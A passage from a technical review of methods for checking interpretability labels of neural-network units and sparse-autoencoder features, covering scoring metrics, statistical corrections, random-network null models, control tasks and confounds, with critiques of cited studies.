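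Even a sound score can fail if the sample is biased. The original GPT-4 procedure computes a correlation on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the unit. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each, the correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units. Suppose a unit responds to flying birds, its label is "bird", and 1% of pictures show a bird. Then 25 random pictures contain no bird 78% of the time, so the sample has no bird that isn't flying to show that the label is too broad. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed its scores on random text alone and found them significantly lower, although its features still outscored the alternatives. Some of that drop comes from the sampling rather than the labels, because a small random sample may contain hardly any text that activates a rare feature.

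Generated test inputs have the opposite bias. PRISM's tests compared generated text with ordinary text and counted the ordinary text as not fitting the label, though some of it does, so the record has missing labels. A score that ignores missing labels is then the practical choice, but it will overrate narrow labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining them into F1.

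### Units whose function is known

A reliable score should also rank correct labels above incorrect ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units with a known function, such as a classifier's output units, as the INVERT paper also did. They scored every pairing of these units with candidate labels and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, while random scores would give about 0.

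Correlation did best, with 0.88. Cosine similarity had 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and the IoU and F1 both had 0.81. (The IoU and F1 always produce the same ranking, since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).) Recall had only 0.67, and correlation on the biased mixture had 0.66. The IoU probably does worse than correlation because it needs a threshold and ignores how active the unit is. Cosine similarity has the flaw that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score, even though the unit still responds to the same things. Precision reached 0.80, almost as much as the IoU, despite failing the missing-labels test. So the tests rule out scores that miss some kinds of error, but they don't predict very well how often a score picks the right label from a given list.

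A method can also do well on one score but not on another. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve the labels of image units over several rounds. It tuned this procedure to two scores, the AUC and the difference in average activation with and without the predicate. Both correlate only weakly with the Pearson correlation, which was sometimes higher in a version without the repeated improvement.

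The usual scores may not detect fine differences between labels. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) labelled features from a network's responses to bird photographs, giving the labelling model up to three kinds of evidence. Across four combinations of evidence, the IoU stayed between 0.232 and 0.248, and a standard measure of how well text fits an image stayed between 0.202 and 0.204. The paper argues that such scores capture only a rough correspondence in meaning. That's a fair reading if the extra evidence improved the labels, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

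### Would other pictures give the same label?

A score is an estimate from a limited number of inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far it can be from the true score, meaning the one that an unlimited supply of similar inputs would give. For the IoU, the margin of error is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

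where $m$ is the number of predicates on the list, $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong, and $n$ is the number of inputs on which the unit is on, the predicate is true, or both. With probability $1 - \delta$, the measured scores of all the predicates are within $r$ of their true scores. The true score of the chosen label is then at most $2r$ below that of the best label on the list.

Suppose $n$ is 200 and the accepted risk is 5%. The margin is 0.10 for a single predicate, 0.17 for a list of 1,825 and 0.21 for a list of two million. The margin therefore grows slowly as the list gets longer, but much faster as the number of relevant inputs falls. A margin of 0.17 is useless for a label like "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, and reducing it to 0.01 with 1,825 predicates would take about 56,000 relevant inputs. The formula describes a worst case, so the actual error will usually be smaller.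 It also assumes that the inputs are independent. Network dissection has a very large number of positions, but 196 positions from the same photograph are not independent.

The margin shrinks at different speeds for different scores. In simulations with a predicate that was true of one input in 1,000, the AUC and recall were much less reliable than precision and the IoU. Accuracy stabilized fastest for both rare and common predicates, but that is no reason to use it. As the table above shows, it is stable because it's close to 1 whether or not the label is right.

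To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw a new dataset of the same size from the original inputs, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method again. They do this 100 times, then add labels to a set, from most to least frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the runs. If a unit gets "snow" in 70 runs, "ice" in 20, "cloud" in 6 and other labels in 4, the set is "snow, ice, cloud". On ResNet-50, network dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses words with a model trained to match pictures to text, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering".

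They also prove a lower bound on the probability that such a set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other label's by some margin. A unit that responds equally to cat faces and car fronts violates the second assumption if the list has no "cat face OR car front". Repeated draws also can't supply anything missing from the original pictures, so if none of those has a ball pit in a dining room, the draws won't show how the unit responds to one.

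"Faithful" in the paper's title means that a label's true similarity to the unit is high. The guarantees don't cover whether the network uses the unit to produce its output. For example, in the three-unit network that adds $i$, $j$ and $k$, the label "$i + j$" fits unit A perfectly on every possible dataset, but the output doesn't depend on unit A.

When language models write the labels, the scores can vary a lot even if the descriptions stay similar. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated the scoring of SAE features in two language models, changing one step at a time, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between features, where 1 means all of it. For the score that compares predicted with true activations, rewording the descriptions left this figure at 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other. Drawing a different random set of example texts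 lowered it to about zero. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would. Average scores changed much less, so others may be able to reproduce a paper's average score but not its list of "best-explained" features.

### Nearly a million comparisons

Network dissection compared 512 units with 1,825 predicates, which makes 934,400 pairs. If no unit were related to any predicate and a researcher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about 46,720 pairs would still look significant, or 91 per unit. Network dissection uses a 4% IoU cut-off instead of a significance test. This excludes most coincidences because they tend to have a lower IoU, but it doesn't show how many labels to expect by chance.

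The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With about a million comparisons, a pair would need a p-value below about 0.00000005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.) Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied the correction to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used emergency department data, with diagnostic codes as the predicates, and four prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would need intensive care. For each task, they looked for the unit that stood out most for a single code. Only two of these four units were significant after the correction.

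In one of the two failures, the unit most strongly associated with transport accidents, out of 2,304 units, had a corrected p-value of 1.00. Some unit has to rank first for every code, so ranking first is not evidence that the label is right. The two significant units passed because each was much more strongly associated with one code than with the others.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compared 24,576 SAE features between inputs that a small language model got right and inputs it got wrong. Without a correction, about 1,229 features would pass at the 5% level by chance. The paper used Holm's refinement of Bonferroni's method, which limits the probability of even one false finding. Such a strict correction made sense because someone was going to read the description of every feature that passed, and a description can easily make a chance result look meaningful. Such corrections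 are not yet routine. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Someone who wants a list of promising features may accept a few mistakes on it. The false discovery rate is the share of the list that is false, averaged over many repetitions of the study. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a technique called knockoffs to limit this rate when looking for SAE features related to whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

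1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, the knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they are made without looking at the reviews' ratings.
2. Train one classifier to predict the rating from the features and their copies together, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the feature's own weight. Call the result $W_j$.
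4. Choose the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le 10\%$$

and keep the features with $W_j \ge t$.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of features that lose badly is an estimate of how many useless features won by as much. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a small language model on 4,096 sentences, and kept 129. The formula adds one to the number of features that lost by the same margin and divides by the number kept, and the result can't exceed 10%. At most 11 features can have lost by that margin, since 12/129 is below 10% and 13/129 is above it.

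The guarantee is that at most 10% of the selections are false on average over many repetitions, so any one list can be worse. Enkhbayar overstates this by saying that researchers can now report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The guarantee also requires copies that imitate the features' distribution, and these copies were drawn from a normal distribution. They can't be very good imitations, because SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero (one of the ten strongest was active on only 5% of sentences).

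The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. If two features carry almost the same information, the classifier may give all the weight to one of them, which makes the other look useless. A feature is "real" here if it helps predict the rating people gave the sentence. The test doesn't use the language model's output, so it measures how well a feature matches its label, not whether the model uses the feature.

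### Comparing a network with random ones

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made so many comparisons without correcting for them that parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT network with random values for all its weights, and similarly found several combinations of units whose activation had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive.

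A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and no such correction will remove that result, because the effect is real even though it isn't due to anything the network learned. Detecting this requires a null model, which is a network that resembles the original but lacks the structure in question.

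1. Compute a score $T$ on the trained network, for example a probe's accuracy.
2. Create $B$ null models, for example copies of the network with new random weights. Repeat the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe.
3. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the test valid for any number of random networks and prevents $p$ from being zero. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Either number is enough to test one layer at the 0.05 level, but testing all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 239.

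Instead of using random weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers, use a partly trained network, or shuffle the labels. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) shuffled the labels for features in models that control robots. It scored 12 descriptions by how well they identified the video clips on which a feature was active, then repeated this with descriptions that belonged to other features. The real descriptions had an average AUC of 0.76 and beat the swapped ones in 11 of the 12 cases, by 0.17 on average. But for one feature the real description scored 0.97 and the swapped ones 0.92, because several features in the same task responded to similar movements. With only 24 clips per case, each individual AUC was uncertain by about 0.2. The paper treats its method as validated overall but each description as a hypothesis, which seems right.

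### Three experiments with 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three kinds of information that probes can find in language models, using 100 random networks for each.

| Information | Network | What was random | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of a film review | BERT | all weights | none |
| part of speech of a word | BERT | all weights | only the middle ones |
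| latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | all weights except the word embeddings | the late ones, clearly |

Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. The trained BERT's lead over the random networks did grow in the later layers. A comparison with guessing alone would have made these results look like strong evidence that BERT represents sentiment.

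The third experiment kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before the first layer, but randomized the layers. The probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates it could predict, was already about 0.45 for the embeddings alone. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly, leaving the trained network about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. This null model is a narrower test than the other two because it tests only whether the trained layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain.

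The result for sentiment doesn't show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment. They clearly contain it, or the probes could not have done better than guessing. The random networks contain it too, because random layers don't destroy the information in their input. Suppose that a vector $x$ counts how often each word occurs in a review, and that the weights $w$ give a good estimate of the sentiment, with positive values for words like "wonderful" and negative ones for words like "dull". Let a random layer compute $h = Rx$, where $R$ is a table of random numbers. If $R$ is invertible, as a random square table almost always is, a probe with the weights $(R^{\top})^{-1}w$ gives exactly the same answers from $h$ as $w$ did from $x$:

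$$\left((R^{\top})^{-1}w\right) \cdot (Rx) = w \cdot x$$

BERT's layers aren't linear, and they have far fewer units than there are words, so they lose some information. But a probe can still get most of its accuracy from what remains. The comparison with random networks therefore measures how much training added to what a probe could already get from the words. For sentiment, that addition was too small to detect with 1,000 sentences and a linear probe on averaged activations. The trained network's lead grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger sample or another way of reading the layers might detect the addition.

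### Control tasks

The control tasks that Belinkov described keep the network and change the predicate, the reverse of a null model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested ELMo, a language model of the time, on parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigned each word one of the 45 possible tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

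| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three have nearly the same accuracy on parts of speech, but the large probe could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. On another task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it didn't reliably help. Making the hidden layer very small worked better.

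Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This is likely because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

Low selectivity can reflect what the network encodes as well as what the probe learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that adds a prompt to a language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, so it looked like the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Some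 of that success can come from the network, which encodes the identity of the word it is reading.

Random tags for words are the right control only if memorising words is the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would succeed when pasted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might learn only to recognise position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average depending on the model, so they must have used information other than position.

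### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A language model can accurately describe a feature that did not come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then tested whether a language model could use each description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

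In many settings, especially for the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When each token's embedding was replaced with new random numbers every time it occurred, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell to about the level of guessing. So the scores do measure something, but a consistent representation of each word is enough to make them high. For example, a feature that is active on the word "the" is easy to describe, and a random network has many such features.

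In the random networks, each feature tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The average description score doesn't capture this difference. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* later found this type of score to be the least reliable of the four it examined, but that can't fully explain the problem, because Heap and colleagues got similar results with another type. The problem also doesn't always occur. Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers could tell trained from random networks by such scores when the network had only one layer, and that SAEs extracted much more useful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

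*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the directions at their random starting values throughout training. Another used an encoder, the part that determines when each direction is active, that was random apart from its thresholds. A third let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on the standard tests. Their descriptions scored 0.87 against 0.90, and probes that used only a few of their features scored 0.69 against 0.72.

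The third version is a weaker null model than it may seem, because its autoencoder can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, which can raise its similarity to a useful direction at right angles to the start from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in a layer with 2,304 units, like the one tested, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version's good scores are therefore less surprising than those of the versions with fully frozen parts.

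Their other experiment doesn't have this problem, because they created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among those most often active.

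## Does the feature track the predicate or something that accompanies it?

Random networks and control tasks help show whether a match comes from what the network learned, but not what the feature responds to. A feature that is active on pictures of snow may respond to the snow or to something that usually appears with it in the test pictures, such as a blue sky. The sky is then a confound, a property that accompanies the predicate in the data and can produce the match even if the feature doesn't respond to the predicate.

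### A sky feature with a snow label

Suppose that 100 test pictures contain the following combinations, and that one feature responds only to snow and another only to blue sky.

| Picture | Number | Snow feature | Sky feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow, blue sky | 45 | on | on |
| snow, no blue sky | 5 | on | off |
| blue sky, no snow | 5 | off | on |
| neither | 45 | off | off |

Snow and blue sky are both present or both absent in nine out of ten pictures. If we score a feature that detects blue sky against the label "snow", its precision and recall are both 90%, its AUC is 0.9 and its correlation is 0.8. Its IoU is 45/55, or 82%, far above the 4% threshold used in network dissection. Using a million pictures with the same mix would make these figures more precise but not lower. If "blue sky" isn't on the list of predicates, "snow" may well be the best label available.

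The two features differ only on the ten pictures in the middle rows, and the sky feature predicts snow incorrectly on all ten.

A real feature may also respond to both snow and blue sky. If its average activation in the four rows is 3, 2, 1 and 0, then snow adds 2 and blue sky adds 1. Someone who compared all the pictures with snow to all those without would get averages of 2.9 and 0.1, and would attribute the whole difference of 2.8 to snow.

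### A probe that detected an absent predicate

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested what happens when the predicate is missing from the network. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts the one before it. In the standard dataset for this task, contradictions often contain words like "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the predicate "contains a negation word" accompanies the class "contradiction". The researchers trained a network only on sentence pairs without negation words, so representing such words would not have helped it do the task. Then they froze the network and trained a linear probe to detect negation words from its last layer.

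They repeated this with several datasets for the probe, varying the share of examples in which the predicate and the class agreed, which they call $\kappa$. The two are unrelated when $\kappa$ is 0.5. In the snow table, $\kappa$ would be 0.9. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as it should be if the layer contains nothing about negation. The accuracy rose roughly in proportion to $\kappa$.

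The layer encodes whether the sentences contradict each other, because the network's task is to detect contradictions. If the network makes no mistakes, a probe that predicts negation whenever the layer indicates a contradiction will be right in a share $\kappa$ of cases, or 80% if $\kappa$ is 0.8.

The layer was the same for every value of $\kappa$, so the rise in accuracy must have come from the probe's data. This holds even though the network started from a pretrained language model, which had certainly been trained on text containing negation words, and a more complex probe might have found traces of them. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial task, where the network was trained to detect number words and the probe to detect long sentences. When they used a layer that did encode sentence length, the probe's accuracy started at about 94.5% and still improved as $\kappa$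 rose, so a confound can also exaggerate a real match.

The checks from the previous section would not catch this. A linear probe can't easily memorise random labels, so its selectivity would be high. A network with random weights is unlikely to encode contradictions well, so the probe would be more accurate on the trained network.

### Why a probe uses the confound even when it doesn't need to

It would be natural to expect a probe to ignore the sky if it can read snow perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that this isn't so for a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. (Under mild conditions, ordinary training on separable data approaches the same solution.) Here is a small example. Suppose a layer has one unit for snow and one for sky, and the probe has four training pictures:

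| Picture | Snow unit | Sky unit | Snow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | no |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | no |

A probe with the direction (1, 0) uses only the snow unit and classifies all four pictures correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, also classifies all four correctly and puts every picture $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Training therefore favors the direction that gives snow and sky equal weight, because the sky happens to agree with the snow in pictures 1 and 3, which are the hardest to classify by snow alone.

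Overall accuracy can't reveal the problem because both probes score 100%. The paper suggests measuring accuracy only on the examples where the predicate and the confound disagree, and comparing it with that of a probe trained on data without the correlation:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on these examples}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe on these examples}} \right|$$

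In the table of 100 pictures, a probe that relied only on the sky would get all ten of these examples wrong, so its spuriousness would be 1.

The error also affects ablation. A common way to remove a predicate from a layer is to erase the probe's direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Kumar and colleagues applied this to networks that didn't use the predicate, so their accuracy shouldn't have changed. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance for every $\kappa$ above 0.5, because the erased directions contained the information the network needed for the task. This drop could be mistaken for proof that the network relied on negation words.

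### One unit, three meanings

Which properties occur together depends on the test data, so a feature's label can change with the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated a unit most. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 of the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

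Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear label, but across all four, the units examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Two people also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the sentences that most activate a unit, the top sentences for a random direction in the layer, or sentences drawn at random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random draws. So the sentences that most activate a unit do have something in common, but so do the top sentences for a random direction.

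Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the layer's activation space. The sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top activations. On Quora, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted without them.

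Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The researchers tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increased. In a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections. In more than three quarters of those, the trend went the same way every time, which would happen in one case out of eight if whether the frequency rose or fell were unrelated across collections. A label can therefore remain accurate when the data changes, but evidence from one collection gives little assurance that it will.

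Units that promote a particular next word may be less vulnerable to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that such units probably behave consistently because they predict the same word whatever the context. The paper's examples also came from a varied collection, with at least two kinds of source for every unit studied. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a unit activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

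### The same network with two sets of labelled pictures

Image networks have a similar problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, took one scene classifier and labelled its units twice with network dissection, using the picture collections ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels. These are four examples, with the IoU in brackets:

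| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway (7.1%) | airplane (18.9%) |
| 386 | autobus (6.7%) | bus (20.0%) |
| 257 | tent (4.2%) | bus (27.9%) |
| 239 | pool table (6.9%) | horse (17.1%) |

The first two units clearly respond to much the same thing in both collections. The other two might be polysemantic. The label from one collection usually scored below 4% on the other, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out, because a predicate that is rare in a collection can't get a high IoU there. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures.

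Concept activation vectors (CAVs) changed as well. For 32 predicates, the average cosine similarity between the two versions of a CAV was below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Both versions still usually detected their predicate well. Different directions in a layer can be equally good detectors, so the change isn't alarming in itself, but it means that the TCAV scores can differ too.

The explanations of whole classes also depended on the choice of picture dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the classifier's answers from the objects in each picture. For "hockey arena", the most important objects were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. The classifier was the same, so at least one of these lists mostly reflects the dataset rather than the classifier.

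They recommend using pictures similar to those the network was trained on. This makes the explanation relevant to the inputs the network will usually receive, but it also preserves the correlations in the training data. If snow and blue sky appeared together in the training pictures, they will appear together in these too.

Their paper also shows that the class itself can be a confound. One explanation of "bathroom" used the predicates toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". They measured difficulty with a separate network, so the result doesn't show how the classifier being explained works. Still, the easiest way for a probe to predict "toilet" may be to detect bathrooms. In that case, it would be backwards to say that the network recognised the bathroom by its toilet.

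### Reasoning, or the words and format that go with it

The same problem has reappeared in research on how language models reason. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested Qwen3-14B on 750 problems of three kinds: deduction, induction, and choosing the best explanation for an observation. A linear probe on one of the later layers identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it might have learned only to recognise which test a problem came from. Each kind of problem came from a different test, with its own vocabulary and style, and one test had two answer options instead of four.

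To check this, they used regression to subtract everything that could be predicted from the test's name, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three categories, and they conclude that the whole separation was due to format. That conclusion is too strong. Each kind of reasoning had its own test, so subtracting what the test's name predicts also removes any average difference between the three kinds. A linear probe would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented them perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the method may remove genuine information.

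The experiment does establish that 100% accuracy was not evidence for a representation of reasoning. No analysis of the activations could have separated the two explanations, because the dataset had no examples that would distinguish them, such as a deduction problem in the style of the induction test. Sahoo and colleagues suggest writing problems of all three kinds in one format, or comparing types of reasoning within a single test.

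Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, went further by changing the text itself. Earlier researchers had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. Ma's team suspected that many of these features respond to words such as "wait" or "therefore". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they tested the 100 SAE features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text.

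1. For each feature, find the words and short phrases on which it is most active.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary text that contains no reasoning, and measure how much the activation rises.
3. If it hardly rises, have a language model guess what the feature responds to and write counterexamples. Some are texts without reasoning that should activate the feature. Others are paraphrases of reasoning that should leave it inactive.

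Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words, depending on the combination, but these figures include weak effects. For the paper's main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect. The researchers examined 248 of the remaining features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given". To count as a counterexample, a text without reasoning had to raise the feature above half of its highest activation on real reasoning, and a paraphrase had to keep it below 5% of that level. Rewording can therefore raise or lower the feature's activation, which would be a serious weakness in a monitor that relied on such a feature.

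The standard was strict, since a feature counted as genuine only if it did not respond to typical phrases and stayed active under every paraphrase that preserved the reasoning. A language model made the final classification. The result covers only single features, so the models may still represent reasoning across many features together.

Ma and colleagues also give a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such words. Suppose that reasoning changes a layer in two ways. The word "wait" adds 3 along one direction, and all other variation between pieces of reasoning adds 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. Both parts have a length of 3. If all the directions are at right angles and the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ is 1, the best code subtracts 0.5 from each strength and sets any negative result to zero. "Wait" keeps a strength of 2.5, and the other 100 directions drop to zero. The penalty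 can therefore discard signal that is spread over many directions, even when that is half of the total, though this idealised case leaves out how the autoencoder learns its directions.

### Can examples specify a predicate?

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. Network dissection and TCAV specify concepts by examples, which are only part of an extension, and many concepts share the same examples. Räz suggests that where we see an airplane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued similarly that pointing at something doesn't settle which aspect of it a word refers to.

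Räz adds Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. In the snow example, "snow" is the best explanation on the list if nobody included "blue sky". TCAV helps by letting users add any predicate they can illustrate with examples, but the examples still don't determine which predicate they illustrate.

Very different combinations of features can fit the same examples almost equally well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct several times on the same statements, with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy was always between 98% and 100%, but the 30 SAE features with the most weight in the unpenalised probe had an IoU of only 0.07 with the top 30 under the strongest penalty.

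Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, disputes that networks store human concepts in single units. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. But for a unit to store a concept, he requires it to be active when the concept applies and also to play the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the evidence for the first requirement weak. Even the best examples in an early paper on network dissection had an IoU of at most 30%, only a small fraction of units passed the 4% cut-off, and up to 37 units in one network shared the label "airplane". He also warns that if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, a direction for "basketball" may really be a direction for "orange".

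Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give reasons to expect a network's hidden features to differ from human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, but a classifier's training doesn't require it to communicate. A classifier also has only one task, which it can often solve with shortcuts. Some training techniques, such as dropout, also discourage a network from relying on any single unit.

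A unit can have an IoU of 5% without a single false alarm, so the low IoUs are a weaker argument than they seem. Several units can also share a label without the label being wrong. Shared labels do count against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but Räz doesn't hold that view. He accepts that networks also spread concepts over many units and even several layers.

The best evidence that features do track their predicates is that some detectors emerge without anyone training them and then work on new data, as VGG-16's airplane unit did on ImageNet. The units that Ramaswamy and colleagues found to be stable across two collections are further evidence. Freiesleben himself cites transfer learning, in which parts of a trained network are reused for a new task, often with little new data. This would hardly work if the features captured only the peculiarities of the original dataset.

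None of this fully answers Räz's argument. A new dataset exposes only the confounds that it doesn't share with the old one, and airplanes appear against the sky in most collections. Transfer learning shows that features are useful for other tasks, but a "shiny tube" feature could be as useful as an "airplane" feature. Still, his argument doesn't make all labels equally doubtful. Each new kind of picture that fits only one of the labels "airplane" and "shiny tube" can rule one of them out, and a label that has passed several such tests is good enough for many purposes.

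### Breaking the correlation

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. Keeping five of each kind of picture from the 100 in the first table would make snow and blue sky unrelated, and the sky feature's AUC for "snow" would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. In the experiment on negation words, balancing the data gave the correct result, a probe accuracy of about 50%.

However, balancing discards 80 of the 100 pictures here, and it is impossible if one of the four combinations never occurs. Each additional yes-or-no confound doubles the number of combinations, so ten such properties produce 1,024. Researchers also can't balance a property that they haven't thought of or can't label.

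Artificial data avoids the shortage because researchers can generate every combination in equal numbers. Räz recommends using artificial data and combining several methods. But a network trained on photographs may respond differently to drawings or computer graphics. Freiesleben and König argue that explanations become hard to interpret when they depend on inputs unlike the training data.

The most direct test uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the predicate. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a predicate $C$ on a classifier's output $f$ as

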